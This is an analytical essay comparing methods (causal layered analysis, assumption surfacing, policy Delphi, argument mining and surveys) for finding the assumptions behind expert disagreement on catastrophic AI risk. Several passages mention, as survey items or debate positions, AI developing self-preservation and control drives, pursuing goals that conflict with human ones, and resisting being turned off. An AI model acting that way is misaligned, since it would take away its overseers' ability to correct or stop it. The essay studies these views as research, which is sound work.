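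The article sets out four scenarios. In the first, the "Wild West Web", companies exploit their users and treat the harm as necessary for progress. In the second, governments regulate as little as they can for fear of missing out on AI. In the third, communities build shared AI platforms that spread wealth. In the fourth, humans, AI and spirit evolve together. None of the four includes AI killing everyone or taking control against people's wishes, the outcomes that the concerned and skeptical camps mainly disagree about.

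A table at the end fills in the four layers for the present and for a better future. In the present, the bottom layer is the surveillance monster, and AI serves a system that concentrates wealth. In the better future, AI is a "partner in evolution" and society resembles a "mycelium network", the underground web of fungus that some scientists think connects the trees in a forest. The policies that go with this image are a digital commons and global regulation for equity.

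The same metaphor came up in a session that was not about AI. Egwuonwu, López and Gershenson describe a CLA class for 25 people in Lisbon in May 2025, with Inayatullah and Milojević among the facilitators. A group discussing political polarization began with "bubbleocracy", in which people float in sealed bubbles, and ended with a mycelium network.

An image that recurs across subjects could reflect a worldview assumption held by the participants, the facilitators or the wider culture, and it is hard to know which. Milojević and Inayatullah say the idea has caught the public imagination, so the image could come from the wider culture. But Inayatullah also questioned and refined the groups' metaphors in front of the class, so his influence is hard to rule out.

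The most practical proposal in the 2026 article is about online forms. Milojević and Inayatullah object to drop-down menus that list only countries that still exist, because people born in Yugoslavia have no correct answer to choose. They want designers to add an "other" option. The argument for this is based on the experience of people who can't complete the form, so it has little to do with metaphors and would be just as strong whatever image of AI anyone held.

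### The PLACARD focus group

PLACARD combines CLA with a set of review questions and with design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of a problem and its solution. *AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* (Tedeschi, Corneli and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at a design patterns conference in Germany in July 2024 to explore how people could use and govern AI to benefit as many people as possible.

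The three participants drew cards from a deck meant to prompt ideas about technology, wrote their thoughts on notes, and stuck the notes to a diagram of the four layers. One participant's cards had a bicycle and the value "security", paired with the goal of spreading out power and diversifying governance. Another's had wine and "autonomy", paired with the goal of creating alternative forms of economy. The goals may have come from the cards too, so they are weak evidence of what the participants wanted. Tedeschi and colleagues don't report what the notes said or derive any AI policy from them.

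All three participants answered a questionnaire afterwards. They said they had learned a new technique, but one wrote that it had been "hardly possible" to understand the concept in the time available. The questionnaire came only at the end and asked about the session, so it couldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind about AI. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the outcome was more about the methods than about the future of AI, which seems right.

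Unusually for this literature, the PLACARD team has also examined how repeatable its workshops are. In *Patterns of Patterns II*, Corneli, Alhasan and colleagues (2024) ask separately whether another team could run the same procedure, whether it would get similar results, and whether it would interpret them in the same way. Repeating the procedure is fairly easy, since anyone can reuse the cards and the timetable. Getting similar results and interpretations matters more for finding hidden assumptions, and nobody has tested for either by giving the same AI question to separate groups. At a 2022 workshop on another subject, some participants enjoyed the conversation but doubted that the cards and structure had contributed anything.

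### Slaughter on assumptions nobody notices

Richard Slaughter's earlier work gave CLA's layers much of their content. His essay *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* (Slaughter, 2024) involved no participants and doesn't mention CLA, but it similarly moves from surface events to deeper causes. It starts with the excitement over ChatGPT, then turns to the weak regulation that let technology companies grow, and then to a "technoscientific" worldview whose assumptions are "operating invisibly at levels below those of critical awareness". Slaughter concludes that society needs new organizations to assess technologies with the long term in mind.

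The test of recognition is hard to use if people can't see their own assumptions, because an engineer who denies holding a belief may be unaware of it. Slaughter gives the example of the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who said that AI is "made by people, deployed by people and governed by people". He takes this to assume that technology is neutral. Li could equally have meant that people are responsible for what AI does, and a follow-up question might have settled which she meant.

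### No published session with both camps

Searches in several wordings, up to December 2026, found no published CLA session that brought together people with opposed estimates of catastrophic AI risk, and none that measured participants' views on AI before and after. Such sessions may have taken place, since facilitators don't write up every workshop. Participants with opposed views shouldn't be hard to find, even within futures studies. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight* describes AGI as one of the most polarizing topics in the field, with some people expecting a breakthrough for humanity and others an existential risk.

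The existing studies are most useful as a record of the range of stories people tell about AI, especially people who attend futures workshops. Many of these stories are about work, surveillance and who holds power, which questionnaires on extinction can easily miss. The AI Safety Camp project's tree mostly left out society. Someone adding it could start from Farrow's observation that the Bangkok group's preferred future doesn't specify who decides which jobs people don't want.

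These studies don't yet show why experts disagree on risk. They don't record anyone's probability of catastrophe, so nobody can check whether people with different metaphors also have different estimates. Guessing the estimates from the tone of a metaphor would be unreliable. In the 2023 project, for example, the skeptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned participants did that people would use AI to make life miserable, so a skeptic might also describe AI as a "surveillance monster".

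Even if people's metaphors clearly matched their risk estimates, the match could be circular, because someone who puts the risk at 60% may choose "AI run amok" to restate that forecast. Their metaphors for other subjects, such as epidemics or wars, would be a better test.

The groups would also need to be larger than most of these. Suppose researchers ran CLA with eleven people from each camp, as many as took part in 2023, and eight of the concerned participants but only three of the skeptics described society as fragile. Even if that image had no connection with camp, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

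## Assumption surfacing and policy Delphi: older group methods and the experiments on them

Researchers have run controlled experiments on some older methods for finding hidden assumptions, so the evidence on them is stronger than that on CLA. One of these methods is strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST), which the management scholars Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed for company planning around 1980.

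The idea behind it is older. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, argued that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions and suggest better ones. Existing techniques often failed to do this, so Mason proposed having planners argue for opposing plans. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979) turned this into a procedure for finding assumptions, working out their effects and challenging them. Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, recommended such conflict for messy, poorly defined problems, a description that fits AI risk.

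### How SAST works

The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a guide for companies, divides the process into five phases. The organizer starts by forming groups of six to eight people. Members of a group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in knowledge and outlook, and each should favor a different policy.

Each group then meets alone, lists everyone with a stake in the issue, and writes down what its plan assumes about each of them. In the third phase the group drops irrelevant assumptions and rates the rest for importance and certainty. Kilmann Diagnostics' *Break the Vicious Cycle of Groupthink Using Assumptional Analysis* describes a test of importance in which the group supposes that an assumption is wrong and asks whether it could still argue for its original conclusion. If it could, the assumption doesn't matter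 much.

In the fourth phase, the groups meet, present their plans and ratings, and debate the assumptions that are both important and uncertain. Finally, they look for a plan they can all accept, or at least agree on what they need to find out.

As an invented illustration, suppose one group supports a two-year international pause in training more capable AI models and another opposes it. They might produce the following list, with importance and certainty rated from 1 to 7:

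| Party | Group for a pause assumes | Importance, certainty | Group against assumes | Importance, certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | They can't hide large training runs | 6, 5 | They would train models in secret | 5, 3 |
| Chinese government | It would join a pause that inspectors could verify | 7, 2 | It would use the pause to catch up | 7, 3 |
| Alignment researchers | They would make good use of two more years | 7, 4 | They learn little without newer models | 4, 4 |
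| Patients | They would lose little from the delay | 3, 5 | They would lose treatments that AI could have found | 5, 4 |

Both groups consider the assumption about China essential and neither is sure of it, so the debate should start there. They might agree that governments should develop a way to verify a pause before deciding whether to have one. Everyone could accept this without changing their estimate of the risk, much as the two teams in the 2025 joint article agreed on disclosure rules while still disagreeing about the future.

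The procedure finds the assumptions behind a plan, but a group could also use it on a forecast by treating "the risk is 20%" as the conclusion to defend. The group would then be using the importance test to look for cruxes without the numbers. Listing the parties would reveal beliefs about governments and companies, which the AI Safety Camp tree mostly left out. It would be less likely to reveal a preference for reference classes over theoretical arguments, because that isn't an assumption about any party.

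SAST should do fairly well on the test of recognition, since each group writes its own list of assumptions. But groups may list the ones they find easiest to defend, and two groups with the same view could well produce different lists.

### Experiments on structured conflict

Researchers have mostly tested the central idea of SAST, which they call dialectical inquiry, rather than the whole procedure. The University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach* describes a version in which one group writes a plan and a short list of its key assumptions. Another group invents a plausible opposite for each assumption, uses it to look for new data and reinterpret the old, and builds a counter-plan. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the plan but doesn't have to offer another. Experimenters often compare both methods with consensus, in which a group talks until its members agree.

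Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory experiment where groups of students worked on a business case. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better assumptions and recommendations than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry did not lead to better recommendations than devil's advocacy, but it did lead to better assumptions. One likely reason is that people who have to reverse every assumption must first find them all, while a critic can go straight to the weakest part of the plan.

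The conflict left members less satisfied, less ready to accept their group's decision and less keen to work together again than members of the consensus groups.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over time with fast-rising middle managers from one company. Both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus.

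Researchers disagree more about which form of conflict is better. The management researcher Richard Cosier argued that the field studies supporting dialectical inquiry weren't conclusive, and that devil's advocacy might bring the same benefits without requiring a second plan. In an experiment of his own, he found no overall difference between the two methods, although the results of dialectical inquiry depended on the context of the decision. *Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry* reports an experiment with groups that met in person or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose better ones than groups using dialectical inquiry.

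*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found the opposite in two experiments, one with final-year business students and one with experienced managers. Participants ran simulated companies instead of analyzing a written case. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in a better long-term position than either of the other methods did. Participants also liked it best, contrary to the earlier finding on satisfaction.

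Together, these results support using some kind of structured conflict instead of plain discussion fairly well. They don't show that a full counter-plan is worth the extra work if the aim is a good decision. The 1986 result favors dialectical inquiry for finding hidden assumptions, but it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### From business cases to AI risk

Differences in commitment are probably a bigger problem in applying these findings to experts on AI than the use of students, since managers also did better with structured conflict. Many of the people arguing about AI risk have held their views for years and built careers on them, while a student who defends a counter-plan for an afternoon can easily drop it afterwards.

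Assumptions are also much harder to judge in debates about AI risk. Someone who knows a business case well can say whether an assumption about a competitor is sound. But a judge who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% may consider "societies usually contain disasters" an excellent assumption, while one who puts it at 20% may consider it the main mistake in the debate. Researchers could use judges from both camps, but the judges might then reproduce the disagreement being studied.

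In the experiments, each group had to produce one recommendation, and the researchers judged how good it was. They did not measure whether two opposed camps understood each other better or moved closer together. The studies are therefore evidence that conflict helps people find assumptions, but they provide little evidence on the test of effect.

Satisfaction matters more with experts than with students, because experts can leave. About half of the experts in the 2022 tournament dropped out, and even more could leave if they disliked the method. The advantage over plain discussion is the finding most likely to carry over, since a group that has to look for assumptions will probably find more whatever the subject. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning mixed groups of concerned and skeptical forecasters to dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or ordinary discussion.

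### Ordinary Delphi and policy Delphi

In the Delphi method, experts answer questionnaires over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful people from dominating. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes the version used at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which panelists also gave reasons for their answers and criticized one another's reasons.

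In that version, organizers asked panelists whose estimates fell outside the middle half of the answers to justify them. Panelists could therefore avoid this work by moving toward the middle, whether or not the other side's reasons were good. Answers converged in most of the early studies, though in a few they split around two values. Convergence alone doesn't show whether panelists learned something or just gave in.

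This matters less when someone can check the answers. *The Delphi Method* (1975), a collection edited by Linstone and Turoff, describes a study of about 50 doctors who looked after workers at the Philips factory in Eindhoven. The doctors estimated the percentage of male employees absent through sickness in various groups. Company records later showed that 12 of the 16 estimates were within 10% of the true figure and the other four within 30%, but no such records exist for checking estimates about AI catastrophe.

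Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 and published it in 1970. It is meant to produce "the strongest possible opposing views" on a policy question, and consensus is optional. In his chapter of the 1975 book, Turoff says such questions have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". Ten to fifty people take part. They state the issue, list the options, vote, explain why they disagree, evaluate one another's reasons and vote again.

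Participants rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and confidence that it is valid. The scales have no neutral point, but people can decline to judge. The separate ratings could test Carlsmith's suspicion that he and the superforecasters differed mostly over how much weight to give the same considerations. His suspicion would be supported if both sides rated an argument as valid but only one rated it as important.

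A policy Delphi can produce a lot of material. In 1970, RAND ran one on civil defense with the US Office of Emergency Preparedness. Participants received about 70 items, circled "should" or "should not", and wrote the strongest arguments they could for the various positions. They wrote roughly eight times as much text as they had been given.

Turoff also noticed that people with strong views often need three rounds before they begin to argue carefully. At first they think their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct this. They don't realize that the other side also thinks it has a case until the third questionnaire arrives.

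The planner Jerry Schneider proposed finding the most divisive items by adding up the differences between every pair of subgroups' average votes. Suppose AI safety researchers, superforecasters and economists rate a pause on Turoff's four-point desirability scale, and their averages are 1.5, 3.5 and 2. The differences are 2, 0.5 and 1.5, so the score is 4. The score would still be 4 if the economists' average were 3, because with three groups the measure depends only on the highest and lowest averages. It can also miss a split within a group, since it uses averages.

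Petri Tapio's *Disaggregative policy Delphi* (2003) deals with this by using cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group people by how similar their answers are rather than by their jobs. The organizers can then describe several distinct views of the future instead of one average.

Every version depends heavily on the people who summarize the answers. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) notes that their framing affects how views are relayed to the panel. It also notes that more than 90% of participants have dropped out of some studies. Turoff wanted at least two people on the organizing team so that they could check each other's work. He also advised letting participants suggest new wordings, because votes on policy are very sensitive to phrasing.

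### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a two-round policy Delphi with 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

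The separate ratings of desirability and likelihood were useful. For example, 86% wanted strong global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Someone who saw only the likelihood ratings might have concluded that the panel opposed such governance.

The panel agreed more than Ojanen and colleagues had expected, though their scoring may explain some of this. Unlike Turoff, they used five-point scales with a neutral middle, and they counted neighboring answers together. On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral answer, which they reported as high consensus. The neutral answers could equally mean that those panelists had no view.

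They also changed the feedback by not showing participants the full first-round results or asking them to vote again on the same items, partly because new people joined in the second round. So the study can show which views existed, but not what happens when people with opposing views answer each other.

Participants gave similar ratings for the overall size of AI's risks, but their written comments showed that some were concerned about harms to society in the near or medium term and others about existential risk. A five-point scale from "negligible" to "extreme" can easily hide this division, since two people may both choose "significant" while one is thinking of disinformation and the other of human extinction.

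### A Delphi with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took the ordinary approach in a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants saw charts of the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments, and could then revise their ratings. About 79% completed all three rounds, a much higher share than among the experts in the 2022 tournament.

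For each risk in their own area of expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Assuming organizations and governments took no new measures, participants gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the average was about 17%, falling to 9% if organizations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

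These numbers aren't comparable to the estimates of existential catastrophe in the earlier cases, because the "catastrophic" level included a financial loss of $100 billion as well as a threat to humanity's existence. Two experts could both give it 20% even if their estimates of extinction risk differed a hundredfold. Saeri and colleagues also caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

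The panel agreed most at the extremes. When rating how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, it reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it (the supplement says more than 50%). If the median is the top of the scale, about half the panel must have chosen it, so the second condition is much easier to meet there than in the middle.

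In judging severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without a historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime. They say a Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect that adversarial collaboration would resolve them.

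The comments on misalignment suggest that the different probabilities might depend partly on whether experts assume AI systems can have their own goals. Some experts thought AI systems were unlikely to pursue goals that conflict with human ones, but could quickly cause a catastrophe if they did. Others thought the risk implausible with current designs, and one wrote that harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Participants could read these comments, along with an AI-generated summary, before revising their ratings of the risk.

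In a policy Delphi, the organizers would have turned the claim that AI can have goals of its own into an item in the next round, and everyone would have rated its importance and their confidence in it. The organizers could then have checked whether people who rejected the claim also gave catastrophe a lower probability.

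## Studies that sort views on AI risk into types, 2025 and 2026

In group methods like the Delphi, the people who disagree explain much of their disagreement themselves. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, outsiders instead classified the views, using podcast interviews, a survey, academic papers and manifestos. They also chose the material and the categories, and those choices seem to have affected the results, especially on whether moral values divide the camps.

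### One podcast, analyzed twice

Koçak and colleagues analyzed transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, with 408 speakers. They used language models to pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and to look for the root of each disagreement.

In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the researchers concluded that the two sides on existential risk differ mainly over cause and effect. Pessimists expect advanced AI to develop properties that its designers can't anticipate, while optimists expect designers to keep control of how it behaves. On jobs, the sides differ over whether AI will create many more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technologies did, or will do the new jobs as well. The researchers found no significant disagreement over moral values on either topic.

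The researchers also suggested that one belief, about how limited human rationality is, underlies both disputes. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people make decisions with limited information, attention and ability to work out the consequences. Someone who thinks these limits are severe will doubt that engineers can foresee what a complex system will do. This belief would be a worldview assumption, because it should also affect the person's views on other subjects, such as economic planning. This is the researchers' interpretation of the results, and the study covers only arguments about AI, so it can't show whether the belief affects people's views on anything else.

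LeCun's argument doesn't fit this interpretation very well. He points out that engineers made jet engines safe by adjusting the design over decades, without starting from a general principle of safety. People with limited foresight would work that way. He and Yampolskiy could agree that humans foresee very little and still disagree about whether humanity would survive its mistakes. That disagreement is closer to Karger's idea that forecasters differ over how fragile the world is.

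In September 2026 the researchers revised the study, using the same podcast but a changed procedure. Comparing the two versions gives a rough test of repeatability:

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions about AI's risks and impact | 1,130 | 1,943 |
| Premises in the longest arguments | More than 30 | 15 |
| Arguments with an unstated premise | 96% | 76% |
| Value premises left unstated | Over 90% | Over 40% |
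| Optimists and pessimists use different kinds of premises | Yes | No significant difference |
| Roots of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy | One | Three |

The last difference is partly deliberate, since the first version allowed only one root for each pair of arguments, but the content of the roots also changed. The first version's root was whether people can control advanced AI at all. The revision's roots are whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk with no second chance. Whether designers can reliably make AI obedient is now a consequence of the first. Since the same team got different roots from the same two interviews, another team probably would too.

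The reliability checks don't remove this worry. In the first version, all three language models agreed at least 75% of the time on every task, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. For the revision, human reviewers found few errors in the extracted arguments, but they didn't check how the models had chosen the roots.

The number of disagreements also overstates the amount of evidence. The first version's 1,072 disagreements about existential risk came from just 69 arguments, each used many times. The revision accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the arguments, and the finding that values matter little on existential risk still held.

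### How the podcast study could miss values

That finding depends partly on what the study counted as a disagreement. Two conclusions counted only if one person couldn't consistently hold both, and the study left out differences of emphasis. For example, the claim that AI might cause extinction doesn't contradict the claim that the harm AI does today matters more. The study would probably exclude this pair, even if the people making the claims have very different values.

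In a similar case, the economist Paul Krugman had argued that today's automation isn't a different kind of threat from earlier shifts, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng had argued that talk of alignment distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. The models found no conflicting premises, because Ng's argument was about which problems deserve attention.

The models may also have hidden disagreement when they filled in unstated values. To complete one of Yampolskiy's arguments, they added the premises that extreme suffering and the destruction of humanity are bad, which hardly anyone rejects. An argument can be coherent without a more controversial premise, such as how much future generations matter compared with people alive now, so the models didn't need to add one.

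The values category included some disputes that had nothing to do with morality. For example, the models labeled as a value the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used against existential-risk arguments. They labeled his related view that untestable claims are religious speculation as a definition. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief. Standards of evidence were among the clearest differences between the camps in 2023, but this method splits them across several categories.

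Values mattered more in the podcast's arguments about AI companions than in those about extinction, so the method can detect conflicts over values when speakers argue about them. It is therefore probably true that these speakers rarely gave moral reasons for disagreeing about whether catastrophe is likely.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field asked AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Most of the people invited had written machine learning papers. The statements came from 42 earlier interviews in which researchers responded to standard arguments for concern about AI. A language model extracted the researchers' objections, and Field turned the nine most common into statements.

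The answers formed two groups of beliefs that tended to go together. Field calls one "AI as a controllable tool" and the other "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, and each profession's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Viewpoint | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
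|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

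The professions differ little on whether dangerous drives will emerge but widely on whether people could turn the AI off. The superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's premises differed from him in much the same way.

This comparison includes very few safety researchers, though. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Most came from the fellowship program where Field did the research, so they may have picked up some of their views from one another.

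The tool and agent viewpoints are also patterns in the answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. These people may think the danger is real but exaggerated, which is a coherent view. Describing experts as two camps makes this group easy to overlook.

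The survey's statements came from objections to the case for concern, so it was well suited to finding how far people accept that case. It was less likely to find divisions within either side, such as the 2023 split among concerned participants over whether rapid economic growth would be a good sign.

### Does ignorance look like a worldview?

Field suggests that some experts may be skeptical because they don't know the research on AI safety, not because they disagree with it. If so, reading that research could resolve part of what looks like a clash of worldviews.

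The survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that one measure could account for about 5% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation).

The gap was larger on some questions. Among respondents who knew little about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Among those who knew little about instrumental convergence, 41% believed AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 29% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Even if learning about instrumental convergence caused that entire difference, about seven in ten people who held the belief would keep it.

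Knowing a technical term may also be a poor measure of understanding the idea. Most respondents didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the phrase means. Someone who works with safety researchers will hear both their vocabulary and their opinions, so knowing the terms and sharing the opinions can be correlated without one causing the other.

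The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could equally blame their concern on ignorance of how AI systems work. The survey can't show that only one kind of ignorance affects people's views on risk.

Field also randomly assigned participants to one of four readings. Three, including a passage on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about the dangers of technology. The fourth, a news article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

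Field takes this resistance as support for coherent worldviews, but that conclusion seems too strong. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, which is little time to fill a gap in someone's knowledge.

The survey found only a correlation between experts' exposure to the main safety arguments and their opinions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later overstated this result, citing the survey as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from their varying exposure" to those arguments.

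Ignorance probably explains more of the disagreement among some groups than others. Many machine learning researchers have never looked closely at the case for concern, and some might change their minds if they did, although weeks of study barely moved the skeptics in 2023. A better test would randomly assign researchers like those in Field's study to read about either AI safety or another subject for several weeks, then ask for their risk estimates again months later.

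### Tacit assumptions on one side

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic papers about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work and found 233 items, of which they kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared list of questions about how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and what social conditions it discussed. They give no figure for how often the readers agreed.

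They identified four main assumptions. Many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and its wins at games and benchmarks as steps toward overtaking them. A considerable number assume that AI will become conscious or self-aware, often as a natural result of better performance. Many assume that researchers can calculate the probability and timing of events such as the arrival of AGI. Almost none discuss the things AI development depends on, such as chips, money, companies and politics.

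The last finding is a useful criticism of work that treats AI progress as if it happened by itself. It is less true of the wider debate, much of which takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. *AI 2027*, for example, which came out after the search, is largely about a company's computing power and its relations with governments. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover every publication or point of view.

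Concern about AI risk also doesn't require the assumption about consciousness. Someone who thinks machine consciousness is impossible could accept all six of Carlsmith's premises, because none of them requires AI systems to feel anything.

Many people would not recognize their own views in the review's descriptions of them. Bareis and colleagues describe some of the confidence they found as "quasi-messianic" and conclude that existential risks are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures. They define longtermism as the view that possible future people are more valuable than people alive today. Most longtermists would say instead that future people matter too, and that there could be a great many of them.

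They also count Andreessen among the influential figures who promote the idea of existential risk, and say his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the subject into US policymaking. But on the podcast, Andreessen dismissed arguments for existential risk as unfalsifiable and self-contradictory. This mistake about a prominent critic makes the classification's finer distinctions hard to trust.

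Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames bold claims about AI partly on vague core assumptions and on the worldviews of people with a stake in the field. He adds that some people simply exploit the turmoil around AI. Their claims may reflect their interests rather than their assumptions. In both versions of the podcast study, speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, though in the first version the result was only marginally significant for executives. Self-interest could explain this, but people who aren't worried about AI are also more likely to take a job building it.

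### Skeptics have tacit assumptions too

Bareis and colleagues examined the assumptions behind only one side's arguments, so their review can't show that concerned researchers rely on unstated assumptions more than skeptics do. The first version of the podcast study suggests the opposite. Pessimistic arguments had a slightly smaller share of unstated premises than neutral ones, by about 4.5 percentage points, while optimistic arguments were no different from neutral ones.

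The podcast study also gives examples of premises that skeptics leave unstated. LeCun's case against sudden catastrophe depends on AI safety developing as safety did in other complex technologies. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof depends on the destruction of humanity by AI being an extraordinary claim. The language models had to supply both premises. People concerned about AI risk would reject either one, so the two sides would need to argue about these premises.

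Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* says that extinction caused by a rogue AI depends on "dubious assumptions" about how life, intelligence, technology and society will develop. It adds that researchers can reduce the risk at "multiple natural checkpoints" by dealing with present problems. This argument assumes that the danger will give enough warning and that people will act on it. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about these assumptions when they argued over warning shots.

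Bareis and colleagues make their own assumption when they say that attention to one possible future inevitably takes resources from other problems. That may often be true, but work on one problem could also help with another. For example, rules that make AI companies disclose their safety measures could help against both present harms and future catastrophes. Researchers could check which happens by tracking how much money and legislative time each problem receives.

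The camps disagree about which claim is bolder, so defending the review by placing the burden of proof on whoever makes the bolder claim would already assume one side's view. An unstated assumption can also be true. Listing one side's assumptions is a good start, but deciding between the sides also requires listing the other side's assumptions and finding some evidence about both.

### Three manifestos

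For *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev chose three groups in advance and took one text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represented people worried about existential risk, and Andreessen represented accelerationists, who want faster technological progress with little regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critical scholars, who focus on harms such as surveillance, bias and the exploitation of workers. The paper compares the texts on four points: the future the writers hope for or fear, their social values, their view of science and technology, and how much control they think people have over what happens.

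| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity | Technology brings growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalized communities |
| Main values | Safety and survival | Ambition, achievement and free markets | Justice, care and shared power |
| Who should act | Governments, by agreeing to halt or strictly limit AI | Entrepreneurs, with little regulation | Affected communities, which can refuse harmful technology |

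Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that these are "deeply conflicting visions of society itself". Because the study uses only one text from each group, it is hard to distinguish the group's views from the author's style. They don't report checking whether another reader would describe the texts the same way, and they acknowledge that the study is a snapshot.

The texts also have different purposes. DAIR published its text in 2022 to explain how it does research, while MIRI wrote its text to argue that AI is dangerous. If DAIR had replied to MIRI, it might have said more about whether AI could cause extinction and less about how to pay research participants.

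Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts, despite their differences, are deterministic. Each treats the future as fixed unless people follow its recommendations. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) likewise argues that people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it both accept that AGI is inevitable.

"Deterministic" seems the wrong word for most of this. A doctor who says an infection will get worse without treatment isn't claiming that the future is fixed, and MIRI's proposal for an international halt would make no sense if nobody could stop AI development. The word fits some concerned people better. Yampolskiy, for example, said on the podcast that a global pause isn't feasible.

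Field's respondents didn't share the supposed consensus on AGI either. Only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it, and 42% thought it was too far away to worry about. People who write manifestos about AI are probably much more confident than the average researcher that AGI is coming.

### Do moral values divide the camps?

In all four studies, human control of AI is close to the center of the dispute. Some of this agreement comes from the researchers' methods. Bareis and colleagues included "uncontrollable AI" among their search terms, and Field asked directly about turning AI off. The podcast study is better evidence because the subject came up even though its categories had nothing to do with control.

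The speed of change is another common theme. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, while some of the papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues describe a sudden jump. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes skeptics as tending to see change as gradual, and the two teams behind the 2025 joint article differ in a similar way. Speed is fairly clearly linked to control, since slow change gives people more time to correct mistakes.

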